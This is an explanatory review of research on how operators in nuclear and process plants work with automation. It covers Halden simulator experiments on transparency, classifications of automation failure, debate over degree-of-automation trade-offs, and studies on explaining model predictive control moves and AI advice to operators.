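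Faults interact in a full-scope simulator much as they would in a plant, and even experts find the results hard to predict. *What We Have Learned so Far About the Importance of MTO* (Bye, 2017) describes a test in a working plant's training simulator. The crews lost the water that cools the plant's components and the seals of the reactor coolant pumps. Within a few minutes they had to stop those pumps, start another pump and control the feedwater by hand. The plant's instructors expected the crews to manage because the crews had trained for this kind of event. But an electrical distribution panel had also failed at the start of the scenario, and none of the crews finished in time. The plant then added training on such combinations of faults.

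Even a full-scope simulator cannot reproduce the stakes or the long quiet periods of a working plant. Crews in a laboratory know that something will go wrong that day, but at work they may wait months for a serious fault.

Licensed crews are also hard to recruit, and one of the main Halden experiments had only eight. Suppose eight crews each work with an old and a new display, and seven do better with the new one. If the displays made no difference, a split at least that uneven in either direction would still occur 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Having each crew work under every condition helps because it removes lasting differences between crews from the comparison. But an experiment with eight crews can still detect only large effects, and a finding of "no difference" may mean that the effect was too small to detect.

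### Displaying what the automation is doing

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three full-scope experiments on transparency with licensed crews. The displays in the first two showed the activity of automation that acts on individual parts of the plant. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning) lists five kinds of this automation: controllers; protections; interlocks, which prevent actions that would currently be unsafe; limitations, which keep operating values within preset bounds; and programs, which switch groups of components on or off in a fixed sequence.

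Operators often cannot see what this automation is doing. If a pump doesn't start when an operator presses the button, the pump may be broken or an interlock may be stopping it from starting. An operator who cannot tell the difference may send someone to repair a working pump, or try to bypass an interlock that is protecting it. Both experiments found that crews performed better when the displays showed what the automation was doing.

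Halden had already tested a similar idea with automation that malfunctioned. In *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*, Skjerve, Strand and Saarni (2002) had licensed operators handle two types of malfunction. One interface reported the automation's activity explicitly, in graphics and words, while the other left operators to infer it from the plant's behaviour. The first experiment found that the interface had no clear effect on how well operators and automation performed together, but it showed specific changes that the design needed. The second experiment found a clear effect. Explicit feedback can therefore help operators handle a malfunction, although the first version of a design may help little.

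The first two experiments in Skraaning and Jamieson's later paper may be reanalyses of these same experiments. Halden ran its two "human-centred automation" experiments in 2000 and 2001, and its researchers later reanalysed experiments from 1997 to 2010. If the two pairs are the same, the case for displaying component-level automation rests on two experiments rather than four.

### An agent that ran the start-up

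The benefits disappeared in Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment, where a software agent took over the plant's procedures and had its own displays. The description matches an experiment that Halden ran in 2009. Greg Jamieson presented that agent to a Norwegian forum on control rooms, and his slides appear in the proceedings, *Visualisering og grensesnitt*, edited by Johnsen (2011).

The agent's task was to bring the reactor from a cold start to 50% power. A circular display showed the whole start-up, with one sector for each part of the procedure, and another panel showed the status of the current steps and any alarms. Operators could set the agent to automatic or manual. When the agent encountered a problem, it paused and held the plant in its current state. In one example, it stopped because of a problem with the turbine's seal steam. The operator had to solve the problem and press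 "Continue" before the agent resumed.

According to Bye's summary of the 2009 comparison with a conventional interface, operators using these transparent displays trusted the automation more and worked with it better, but were worse at detecting disturbances. Their overall task performance did not change, and the results for workload and situation awareness were inconclusive. Higher trust combined with poorer detection is dangerous because operators who miss a disturbance have no reason to step in.

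The accounts of this result differ on what made detection worse. The slides in Johnsen's volume report that detection was worse with the agent than without it, while the passage that Bye quotes attributes the problem to the transparent displays. Better displays might still help if the agent caused the problem, but showing operators more would make things worse if the displays caused it. The experiment also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty, which makes the cause harder to isolate.

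Skraaning and Jamieson warn designers not to assume that the benefits of transparency extend from components to agents. A possible reason, according to Jamieson's slides, is that a display can fix the main fault of automation regarded as a machine, which is that nobody can see inside it, but operators must also be able to direct automation regarded as an agent. Operators in the experiment liked the overview, but they weren't sure what to do when the agent paused, and they wanted more control over it. The separate displays may also have drawn their attention to progress through the procedure and away from the pumps and temperatures where a disturbance would first appear.

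The crews generally kept track of the plant despite their poorer detection. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the 2009 data for moments when an operator fell "out of the loop", using performance scores, video, simulator logs, interviews and a button that a process expert pressed during the run. They found 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the operators kept up. After experts examined the 17, the researchers concluded that such high automation had not produced the loss of performance they had expected.

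Research on other agents gives no firmer support for transparency. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed tests of the best-known model for displaying an agent's reasoning, which came from US military research. More transparency improved performance or trust in some tests but not others, and it had little or no effect on awareness of the situation. They also warn that "transparent" has the opposite meaning in fields such as computer networking, where it describes technology so unobtrusive that users do not notice it.

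### Accepting a wrong green tick

In one short study, described by Bye, researchers from Halden and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) directly tested whether operators would accept a wrong judgement from automation. They used a computerised procedure system at the NRC's training centre in Chattanooga. The system checked whether the plant met each condition in a procedure and marked the condition with a green tick or a red cross. In some trials its evaluation was wrong.

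Operators had difficulty detecting these errors, which could lead them to accept an incorrect recommendation. This happened mainly with green ticks, since they checked red crosses more carefully. The researchers suspect that operators take a green tick to mean that everything is fine, although a tick and a cross carry the same amount of information. A simpler reason may also be that operators can move on after a tick but have to stop the procedure to deal with a cross. The study had too few participants to show how common the error would be in a plant. It does suggest that how carefully operators check the automation depends on what it reports, even when the chance of a mistake is the same.

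### Turbine operators in Sweden

Long before it fails, automation can also weaken operators' ability to take over. Andersson (2010), in *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems*, studied turbine operators at the Swedish nuclear plants Ringhals and Oskarshamn by interviewing them and observing simulator training and ordinary shifts. Their automatic turbine system had a manual mode, a fully automatic mode and an intermediate step mode for working through the sequence in stages.

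Andersson studied how well operators could stay in control in each mode. He attributes their loss of skill to a lack of practice in both training and live operation, and traces the out-of-the-loop problem to factors at four levels of the organisation. Bainbridge predicted this decline in skill, and turbine start-up is especially prone to it because a nuclear plant normally runs for months between starts. An operator who always selects automatic mode may go years without starting the turbine by hand, and will then be reluctant to leave automatic mode when it does something odd. Andersson relied on interviews and observation, which show how operators lose practice but not how much slower or less accurate they become.

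### Different ways for automation to fail

In most laboratory tests, automation fails by stopping or giving a wrong output, but many accidents begin with automation doing exactly what its designers intended. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue from three aviation cases that the usual definition of failure is too narrow. They classify automation failures into four groups, and Skraaning (2024) reproduces the full classification in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*.

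| Group | Some of the mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | A hardware fault, a programming error or a loss of power makes the output missing or wrong |
| Systemic automation failure | A faulty sensor triggers erratic behaviour; automatic systems work against each other; automation hides a failed component or operates outside the conditions it was designed for |
| Breakdown between people and automation | The automation enters a hidden mode, gives misleading support or blocks a critical action; authority is badly divided between operator and machine |
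| Human or organisational slip or misconception | Someone activates or deactivates the automation by accident, misunderstands its logic or has had too little training |

An event from one of Halden's own experiments shows how the groups apply. A crew uses a computerised procedure to test the valves that relieve pressure in the reactor. The system opens the valves and then signals them to close, but one stays open. The next step requires all of them to be closed, so the system cannot continue. The operators have to notice the open valve and shut a block valve connected to it. If they don't, a later disturbance will expose the fault again, and the reactor will lose coolant and cool too quickly.

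The procedure system has reached a situation that its steps do not cover, which makes the event a systemic failure on a broad reading. It is not an elementary failure, because the system has power and follows its logic correctly, and the failed component is a valve. If the display doesn't explain why the procedure has stopped, there is also a breakdown between the crew and the automation. Switching the procedure system off would not help much, because the valve would still be open.

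Small changes to the event would put it in other groups and call for other responses. The variations below are invented.

| What happens instead | Group | A suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure computer loses power | Elementary | Continue the test by hand |
| The system takes its own signal as proof that the valve has closed, and carries on | Systemic | Stop the procedure, check the valve's actual position and shut the block valve |
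| The system refuses the operator's command to shut the block valve | Breakdown | Override the refusal, if the rules allow it, or shut the valve by another route |
| An operator starts the test by mistake | Slip | Stop the test and return the valves to their normal positions |

The second variation resembles the misleading valve indication at Three Mile Island in 1979. It is the hardest for operators to detect because the procedure appears to be running normally.

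*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) proposes another classification, based on the kind of skill or knowledge that a task requires. Researchers have not yet established whether operators respond differently to the different groups. Halden has begun to test systemic failures in a smaller laboratory, where one operator runs a single small reactor alone. Skraaning describes a scenario in which the automation keeps working toward its set targets without detecting faults in the process, masks those faults from the operator and counteracts other automatic systems. The researchers want to measure the effect on performance before looking for ways to help. Testing operators alone should yield more data for the same effort, but it removes the colleague who might have noticed the fault.

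### Does more automation make failures worse?

The stuck valve is also central to a dispute about whether the amount of automation predicts how people perform. According to the "lumberjack" model, more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but leaves people less aware of the situation and less able to cope when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, base the model on a statistical review of 18 studies. The Idaho experiment with the simulated mixing plant produced the same trade-off in performance. But Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that few of the 18 studies tested professionals in realistic settings.

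Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the model using data that Halden had collected in 2002 from experienced crews in a full-scope simulator. Eight crews of three handled the stuck relief valve with a manual procedure and with three increasing degrees of procedure automation. The degree of automation had no significant effect on response time or task performance. Situation awareness rose with automation, whereas the model predicts that it will fall. The effect size was 0.30, on a scale where 1 would mean automation accounted for all the variation.

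In their own ratings, however, operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty at higher degrees of automation (effect size 0.20). Wickens and colleagues think that Jamieson and Skraaning dismissed these ratings too readily. The Halden researchers answer that operators may have been uncomfortable with unfamiliar automation without performing any worse. Bye partly supports this answer, having seen operators misjudge their own performance in other experiments. He draws the same lesson from the 2009 agent, which operators trusted although they detected less with it.

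The measure of awareness is a weaker part of the study. After each scenario, operators rated how important various process readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They are right that the two differ, and an operator deciding whether to step in needs to know the valve's position. The Halden researchers reply that nobody has adequately validated any measure of awareness for process control, which is also a reason to treat the reported improvement cautiously.

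Wickens and colleagues also question whether eight crews were enough. The Halden researchers responded by adding data from two more scenarios, which raised the calculated power of the analysis to 94%. Response time and task performance still showed no significant effect (p = 0.78 and 0.70). This makes a large effect on either measure unlikely, at least for the faults in these scenarios.

Researchers disagree about whether the automation failed at all. Wickens and colleagues point out that the valve failed while the procedure system kept working, and that a system designed to help with faults might well improve the response to one. Under Skraaning and Jamieson's broader classification, the event can count as an automation failure. But the lumberjack model is about people who rely on automation that then fails, and a proper test would have included wrong instructions or false ticks. The experiment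 also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show the benefit that the model predicts in exchange for worse performance when automation fails.

Another Halden experiment from 2002, at a simulator run by the French utility EDF, did measure routine performance. Jamieson and Skraaning report that automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on the response to failures, on awareness or on workload. Judging by the degrees of freedom in their analysis, only six people took part. Most were engineers working alone, though a table in their slides lists them as licensed operators. A study this small could easily have missed a moderate drop in performance after failures.

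In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning raise the more basic objection that "level of automation" may not describe real work well enough to predict anything. In a 1998 experiment, specialists had sorted six nuclear scenarios into high and low automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce that ranking from the number of automatic actions, how long they lasted and how much operators did by hand, they could produce almost any ranking, depending on the formula. One interlock may matter far more than hundreds of controller actions in the same scenario. They therefore doubt that designers should rely on such levels in complex workplaces.

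Their doubts about the measure are persuasive, but their experiments do not show that highly automated control rooms avoid the trade-off. In the valve experiment, crews handled a failed component about equally well whatever the degree of procedure automation. The Chattanooga study was small, but it came closer to the situation that worries Wickens and colleagues, because the automation itself was wrong and operators had trouble noticing.

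### What the experiments measured

The main results of these studies do not include how often crews overrode automation or switched it off, though some involve related behaviour, such as accepting a wrong tick or closing a valve after the automation has stopped.

| Study | Main outcomes | Closest to override or switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Skjerve and colleagues | Joint performance of operators and automation during malfunctions | Handling the malfunction, without a separate result for overrides |
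| Skraaning and Jamieson, first two experiments | Human performance with and without displays of component automation | None |
| The 2009 start-up agent | Trust, detection of disturbances, task performance, workload, awareness | Operators could put the agent in manual, but the results do not count how often they did |
| The Chattanooga procedure study | Detection of wrong evaluations | Accepting or questioning a wrong recommendation |
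| Andersson | Operators' accounts of control and skill in three modes | Choice of mode, described in interviews |
| Jamieson and Skraaning | Response time, task performance, awareness, operators' ratings | Closing the block valve, which corrects the plant and leaves the automation in place |

Operators who perform better with a transparent display could be overriding the automation more often, less often, or just as often but at better moments. Researchers could use simulator logs to find out which, since the logs record when an operator takes a controller out of automatic and the researchers know whether the controller was working properly at the time.

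## Experiments on explaining automatic actions to operators

Operators sometimes switch off a properly working controller because they cannot tell why it acted. Ranjan and Kaisare's *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions* cites Forbes and colleagues, who had heard that operators switch off model predictive control (MPC) when it makes a different move from the one they would have made, or when they do not understand its move. Explaining the move might help in both cases. Engineers have designed several ways to do this, but most experiments have measured what people think of an explanation rather than what they do after reading it.

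### A correct move that looks wrong

Suppose the MPC on the distillation column can adjust the steam and reflux flows. The table gives its gains, meaning how far each reading eventually moves when one flow increases by a tonne an hour. All the numbers are invented.

| | 1 t/h more steam | 1 t/h more reflux |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom temperature | +2 °C | −1 °C |
| Pressure drop across the column | +4 mbar | +2 mbar |
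| Top temperature | +0.5 °C | −0.5 °C |

The temperature at the bottom of the column is 1 °C below its lower limit. The feed to the column is increasing, and the controller forecasts that the pressure drop will settle 10 mbar above its upper limit. A high pressure drop warns of flooding, in which rising vapour holds up the liquid and the column stops separating. An operator used to single control loops would add half a tonne of steam an hour and expect the temperature to recover, but the extra steam would raise the excess pressure drop to 12 mbar.

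The controller has to find changes in steam and reflux that satisfy both limits:

2 × steam − 1 × reflux = +1 °C

4 × steam + 2 × reflux = −10 mbar

The controller cuts steam by 1 t/h and reflux by 3 t/h. Deeper cuts in reflux could also keep both readings within their limits, but less reflux makes the top product less pure, so the engineers set the controller to cut reflux as little as possible. The screen shows the steam falling while the bottom is already too cold.

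Solving the two equations for steam shows where the cut comes from:

steam = 0.25 × (temperature change needed) + 0.125 × (pressure-drop change needed)

= 0.25 × 1 + 0.125 × (−10) = −1 t/h

The cold bottom accounts for 0.25 tonnes more steam, and the pressure drop for 1.25 tonnes less. Control engineers call this rearrangement partial pivoting (Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*). The original gains describe what happens when someone changes one flow and leaves the other alone, which is how operators learn a column's behaviour when running it by hand. The pivoted gains describe how the flows must move while the controller holds the process at particular limits. These gains change whenever a different limit becomes active, and some can change sign.

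An operator doesn't need the algebra. A useful message might read:

> Steam is falling by 1 t/h and reflux by 3 t/h because the pressure drop is heading for 10 mbar above its upper limit. The bottom will warm by 1 °C. The top will also warm by 1 °C, which is within its limits but makes the product slightly less pure. If you restore the steam now, the pressure drop will settle 4 mbar too high.

The message lists the active limit, the quality that the controller is giving up, and the result of overriding it. The operator's screens may not show some of this information. *Potential for Explainability in Industrially Deployed MPC* (Garg and Srinivasan, 2024) describes an operator who runs the upstream part of a process while the MPC accounts for variables further downstream. That operator could check every trend on the console without finding the reason for the controller's action.

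A forgotten clamp can also cause an unexpected cut in steam. Suppose somebody on an earlier shift narrowed the reflux limits so that reflux cannot fall. The controller can then adjust only steam, and cannot keep both the bottom temperature and the pressure drop within their limits. Elnawawi and colleagues say that industrial controllers in this situation violate the limit that engineers ranked lower. If that is the temperature limit, the controller cuts steam by 2.5 t/h to keep the pressure drop within its limit, and the bottom temperature ends up 6 °C too low. The operator should widen the reflux limits, which switching off the MPC would not do.

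The message can be wrong whenever the move is wrong, because both rely on the same model and instruments. If the pressure-drop transmitter reads 10 mbar too high, the controller will cut steam by mistake and the message will look just as convincing. An outdated model could mislead operators in the same way. Boder recommends that designers ask shift operators beforehand how they run the unit by hand, including which limits they watch and how they move away from them. A controller built that way should make fewer moves that need explaining.

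### The MPC Elucidator and later displays

The best-known attempt to make MPC understandable is a display called the MPC Elucidator. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) began with a cognitive task analysis, a study of what operators have to notice, work out and decide in their job. They found that the existing screens, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not properly help operators monitor, diagnose or adjust the controller.

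MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a set of slides from a course on human supervisory control, reproduces some of the old screens. One page, for a single temperature in a refinery, lists a present value of 579.3, a predicted value of 579.36, a future value of 579.38, a steady-state value of 581.36, limits of 400 and 600, and more than a dozen settings. Another page shows a grid of gains with 15 rows and 11 columns. To explain the cut in steam from such pages, an operator would have to find the active limits on one page, the flows still free to move on another and the gains on a third, and then do the pivoting mentally.

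The redesign put alerts and a summary on an overview screen and plotted the recent history of each variable, including what the optimiser had been doing with it. A small symbol for each variable showed its value against the limits the operator had set and the fixed engineering limits outside them. The symbol changed when the value neared or passed a limit, when the controller was holding the variable at a setpoint, and when a valve was fully open or closed. It also showed whether the control objective was to maximise the variable, minimise it or return it to a resting value.

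Showing both sets of limits should make clamping easier to spot, since a clamped flow would appear as a very narrow range inside a wide one. Elnawawi and colleagues, crediting Guerlain's group, say the faulty instrument or other condition behind a clamp may last for days or weeks, so the reminder would be useful.

Guerlain and colleagues present the Elucidator as a design case study. They conclude that a good interface can make advanced automation much less complex to operate and improve people's understanding of it. Neither conclusion is evidence that operators left the controller on more often when it was acting correctly. The Elucidator also relied mainly on continuous display, so operators still had to work out the reason for an action from the symbols.

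Elnawawi and colleagues learned from contacts in industry that plants did not adopt the design as widely as its supporters expected, and many of the problems it addressed remain. The MPC on the catalytic cracker at the Burnaby Refinery in British Columbia has more than 100 variables. Each has a measurement, a target, an upper limit and a lower limit, so somebody might need to check over 400 trends. Elnawawi's group proposes interactive charts that colour the gain matrix, hide the variables that play no part in the current solution and pivot the rest. They demonstrate the charts on industrial cases by following the steps an engineer would take to diagnose a controller. An operator deciding whether to restore the steam may have only a few minutes, rather than the hour an engineer may have for a diagnosis.

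More recent work uses methods from explainable AI, which show why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan (2024), in *Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches*, apply such a method directly to the controller's equations to calculate how much each input contributed to a move. For the column, the result might resemble the split between +0.25 and −1.25 t/h of steam. They use a simulated stirred reactor and then the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem based on a chemical plant. Like Garg and Srinivasan in their earlier paper, they start from reports that operators disable MPC when they cannot follow it, and they expect explanations to increase operators' trust. The reports make this expectation reasonable, but calculating an explanation correctly doesn't test whether it increases trust.

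### Liking, understanding, trust and reliance

An explanation can improve operators' satisfaction, understanding, trust or correct reliance without improving the other three, though papers on explanation often treat these outcomes as if they improved together. An operator may like the message about the pressure drop because it is short and polite. An operator who understands it could predict what the controller will do when the feed falls again. Trust appears in ratings, and correct reliance in what the operator does. Only correct reliance protects the column, and here it means leaving the steam alone when the controller is right and restoring it when the transmitter is faulty.

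In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested understanding among 14 control-room operators in Sweden, eight from mining and six from pulp production. An AI model forecast a key measurement in a slow process, and a dashboard explained the forecast by showing how much weight the model gave to each sensor and each moment in the recent past. For safety, the operators used the dashboard in a room away from the controls.

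In the main test, the researchers covered a new forecast and asked the operators to predict it from the explanations. An operator who understood the model should have been able to use the sensor weights, but by the paper's count only 4 of the 13 did. The others predicted where the process was going from the sensors they normally watch, as they would on shift. All eight mining operators had trouble finding the information they wanted, and the dashboard left out sensors they normally use.

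The operators in the experiment had little reason to do anything other than predict the process, which is a sensible way to do the job. But an operator who predicts the process well may still not know when the model will fail. Brorsson and colleagues recommend that future tests balance correct and incorrect forecasts, because otherwise someone who predicts the process will often match the model by accident. Their study did not measure reliance, because it did not ask operators to accept or reject a forecast.

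Sensor weights may be the wrong kind of explanation to give an operator. Those who knew less about AI had significant gaps in understanding what the weights meant. ITEA's *Human Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from a European research programme, recommends explanations that are clear, relevant to the industry and possible to act on. "The pressure drop is near its limit" meets that standard better than a chart of sensor weights, because the operator can check the pressure drop and knows what to do about it.

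### Trust after an explained mistake

In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) tested two versions of an AI maintenance aid with three experienced press-line operators at a car factory. One version showed only warnings and error codes. The other added causes, an indication of confidence and recommended repairs. The operators dealt with four simulated faults using each version. Apak reports that their trust was steadier and their awareness higher with the fuller version, but gives no figures for either.

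Apak acknowledges that three people were too few to settle the question. The operators also saw the same faults in both versions, so they may have learned from the first round. The fuller version told them what to do as well as why, and the instructions could have helped even without a reason. Apak also states in a table that operators tend to disable an unexplained system because of false alarms, but the table is a conceptual comparison, and the experiment did not measure whether operators disabled the system.

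*Trust Development and Explainability* reports on a much larger experiment from outside industry, in which 171 people prepared for a daily quiz for seven days with help from an assistant called PLANT. Participants believed that PLANT automatically picked out the most useful parts of a text, but the researchers were making the selections. On the fourth day, two of the four groups received a bad selection. From the start, one of these groups had been able to read a general account of how PLANT worked, and after the mistake it received a notice that one of the language models had malfunctioned and that the problem was fixed. The other group received no explanation at any point.

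General explanations made no clear difference to trust on the first day (86.2 with them and 85.0 without, on a percentage scale) or later, as long as PLANT worked. The bad selection lowered trust, which on the fourth day averaged 74.4 in the groups that had received it and 86.7 in the others. A day later, trust had recovered to 84.8 among people who had received an explanation and 79.7 among those who had not, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.19).

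The researchers concluded that the explanation had not restored trust, though their figures are a little more favourable than that. As they had predicted, trust rose significantly more from the fourth day to the fifth in the group with an explanation. However, the two groups' averages over the two days were almost the same, so the group with the explanation must have had lower trust on the fourth day. Its trust recovered more partly because it had fallen further. The notice may have alerted people to a mistake that others overlooked, since some of those interviewed said that the malfunction had not bothered them much.

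The notice also combined a reason with an assurance that the fault was gone. An operator who hears "the transmitter read high and we have replaced it" has good grounds to trust the controller again, mostly because the transmitter has been replaced. Participants could ignore PLANT and read the full text, but the paper's results are trust ratings. A bad selection also cost participants at most a few euros in quiz bonuses.

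### AI advice in a simulated chemical control room

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) studied 47 people who ran a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with an AI adviser and some without. The adviser used an influence diagram, a probability model built from the plant's physical equations, to identify the fault and compare possible actions. It then used software trained by trial and error to suggest exact values for the settings.

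In one scenario, the automatic control of nitrogen to a tank failed and the pressure began to fall. The adviser identified the fault and its possible consequences, and recommended switching the nitrogen control to manual and setting the flow to 5.6 cubic metres an hour. Switching to manual was the right response, and the experimenters timed how quickly participants did it. Participants with the adviser were faster than those without it in the two nitrogen scenarios, but the groups did not differ clearly in a third, more complicated scenario involving the reactor's cooling.

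Abbas and colleagues report that participants performed better and had a lower workload with the adviser. They say in their abstract that situation awareness also increased, but warn in their introduction that it may fall and that people may rely too heavily on the advice. The choice of measure may partly explain this discrepancy. In these experiments, participants' ratings of their own awareness after each scenario did not differ clearly between groups, but those with the adviser did worse when asked questions about the plant during the scenario. Someone who follows a correct recommendation can fix a fault quickly without learning much about the plant, and will be poorly prepared if the next recommendation is wrong.

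These experiments cannot separate the effect of the reason from that of the advice, because the comparison group had neither. A third group that saw the recommendation but not the fault or its consequences would have made this possible. Most participants were students, as in the pasteurisation experiments. In the second nitrogen scenario, the adviser's first diagnosis was wrong, and it changed to the right one after ten seconds when the fault persisted. The comparison of response times covers the whole scenario, so it does not show how people treated explained advice that failed.

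Abbas and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a participant would handle an upset successfully, using the plant's records and the participant's actions. Its predictions were correct 95.8% of the time. The researchers suggest that a later version of the adviser could use such predictions to offer to take over, if the operator approves. The operator would then need to be told why the adviser is offering to take over, as well as why it proposes a particular action.

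### When the explained advice is wrong

Engineers who want operators to keep MPC on expect explanations to reduce needless overrides. But an explanation that persuades people to accept correct actions may also persuade them to accept wrong ones. An experiment can test this only if it includes both kinds of action and counts how often people accept each. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments with professionals, though neither group worked in a control room.

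In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory each checked 200 images of electronic products for defects. All of them saw an AI's quality score from 0 to 100, and some also saw a heatmap that marked where the AI had found a possible defect. In the second experiment, 113 radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either the score alone or the score and a heatmap. The scores were identical in both groups, so any difference between the groups came from the heatmap.

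| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Factory workers and radiologists both overruled correct advice less often when they had the heatmap, as the engineers had hoped. Factory workers also caught more of the AI's mistakes with it. Radiologists caught fewer, but that drop may be due to chance.

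If the drop is real, whether the heatmap helps radiologists depends on how often the AI is wrong and how bad it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one. The heatmap gains 9.7 percentage points when the AI is right and loses 6.9 when it is wrong. If the two errors are equally bad, the heatmap does more harm than good only when the AI is wrong in more than about 58% of cases. If accepting a wrong answer is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 7%. In a plant, restoring the steam needlessly may waste an hour of good production, while accepting a wrong move near a safety limit may be far more than 20 times as harmful.

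The factory workers could probably check the explanation more easily than the people reading X-rays. When a heatmap points to a missing component, the worker can look at that spot and see whether the component is there, and Siemens also gave everyone a picture of a faultless product for comparison. A faint shadow on an X-ray may stay ambiguous even when someone knows where to look. An explanation of an MPC move falls between the two, because the operator can check that the pressure drop is near its limit but can't check a forecast of where it will be in an hour. The message would be easier to check if it also included an independent reading that ought to agree, such as a level or temperature that changes when a column starts to flood.

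Without such a check, a reason may affect operators in the same way as the green tick in the Chattanooga study, where they had trouble noticing that the procedure system was wrong. The system can give equally plausible reasons for correct and incorrect actions, and a busy operator may take any reason as evidence that the action is right.

Apak's conceptual table predicts that explanations will speed up decisions, but Senoner's experiments do not support this. Factory workers took 5.01 seconds per image without the heatmap and 4.88 with it, and the radiologists' speed did not clearly differ either. Heatmaps take almost no time to read, so a written reason would be more likely than a heatmap to slow an operator down. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, still described the effects of explanations on performance, trust,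 workload and awareness as not fully understood.

None of these experiments counted how often operators switched off a controller that explained its abnormal actions. The belief that explanations keep MPC switched on therefore rests on operators' complaints that they could not understand the controller, and on results from other tasks, such as the drop in needless overrides at Siemens. This evidence makes the belief plausible when the controller's moves are correct, but when they are wrong, it is unclear whether explanations make operators more or less likely to switch it off.

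Ranjan and Kaisare have built a simulator that could test whether explanations change how operators respond to unexpected automatic actions. It has two reactors and a separator, with a model predictive controller (MPC) that sends temperature targets to ordinary control loops. Researchers can introduce disturbances and failures, and the software records every keystroke and mouse click. They could explain each surprising MPC move to one group of operators but not another, make some of the moves wrong, and count how often each group switched the MPC to manual.

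### Reasons before, during and after an action

Researchers running such an experiment would also have to decide when to show the reason. Papagni (2022), in *Explainable artificial agents*, says that people are most likely to need an explanation when they start using a system and when something unexpected happens. Research is less settled on whether the explanation should come before or after the action. *Trust Development and Explainability* cites studies in which explanations given after an action had no effect on trust, and others which suggest that explanations during use help people understand particular decisions. The main advantage of giving the reason early is that the operator can still use it to prevent a mistake, and trust ratings may not capture this.

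An adviser like the one in the Turin and Dublin experiments can always give its reason first, because nothing happens until the operator acts. MPC can often do so too, since it plans its moves ahead. A message that the steam will fall over the next half hour would prepare the operator for the change and leave time to check the pressure drop. But the controller recalculates every minute and may change its plan, and an operator who receives revised forecasts every few minutes will soon stop reading them. It would be better to announce only large moves and moves that go against what a single control loop would do.

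A reason given during the action is still useful on a slow process. After the MPC cuts the steam, the column may take an hour to settle, and the operator can restore the flow at any time before then. This is when the operator most needs to know what an override would do. In the example, the effect of an override also changes as the column settles. Restoring the steam before the reflux has fallen would leave the pressure drop 10 mbar too high, compared with 4 mbar if the operator restores it afterwards.

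A protection system can trip a reactor or disconnect a line in a fraction of a second, so the operator can only be told why afterwards. The explanation comes too late to prevent the action, but it can still help the operator decide whether to reset the equipment, how soon to restart and whether to ask for a bypass. A record showing that the pressure did cross its limit would be a reason not to bypass the protection, while a jump in a single transmitter that the others didn't show would suggest that the instrument needs repair. The PLANT experiment is the closest of these studies to that situation because its notice arrived after the mistake, but its participants had no equipment to restart or protection to bypass.

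## Plant records of automation switched off or constrained

Plant control systems record whether each controller is in automatic or manual, often every minute for years, so engineers can calculate how much of the time operators leave it in automatic. The experiments on explanation did not collect this kind of data. Most of the published figures come from companies that sell monitoring software or services. These companies see far more plants than a university researcher could, but they also profit when managers worry about neglected controllers.

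### Control loops in manual

AIChE's *Troubleshooting Process Control Problems* (2020) gives a simple way to do the count. An engineer takes a week of one-minute records, scores each minute 1 if the loop was in use and 0 if it was in manual or otherwise inactive, and averages the scores to get the loop's service factor, or uptime. AIChE rates a service factor above 90% as good and one below 50% as poor, but makes an exception for controllers that a plant needs only in certain kinds of operation.

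Around 2000, Desborough and Miller of Honeywell, which sold a monitoring service for control loops, classified 26,000 PID controllers from many process industries in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*. They rated 32% acceptable or excellent and another 32% fair or poor. They classed the remaining 36% as open loop, meaning the controller was not correcting the process. A controller went into this class if it was in manual, or its output was stuck at a limit, for more than 30% of the data.

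Operators had not necessarily abandoned all the controllers in this 36%. Each controller's data consisted of 5,000 readings. If readings were taken every ten seconds, for example, they would cover about 14 hours, and a controller would count as open-loop after a little over four hours in manual. A controller holding its valve fully open would also count, even if nobody had touched it. Desborough and Miller add that some open-loop controllers were in their normal state, such as one for a bypass flow used only during start-up. Many others were obsolete or could not run in automatic because of a plant operating problem.

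They also say that almost 30% of sampled controllers were in manual because an operator had intervened. If this figure describes the same 26,000 controllers, outputs stuck at a limit would account for most of the gap between it and 36%. But a record of manual mode doesn't show who selected it, and an obsolete controller may have been in manual since before the current operators started.

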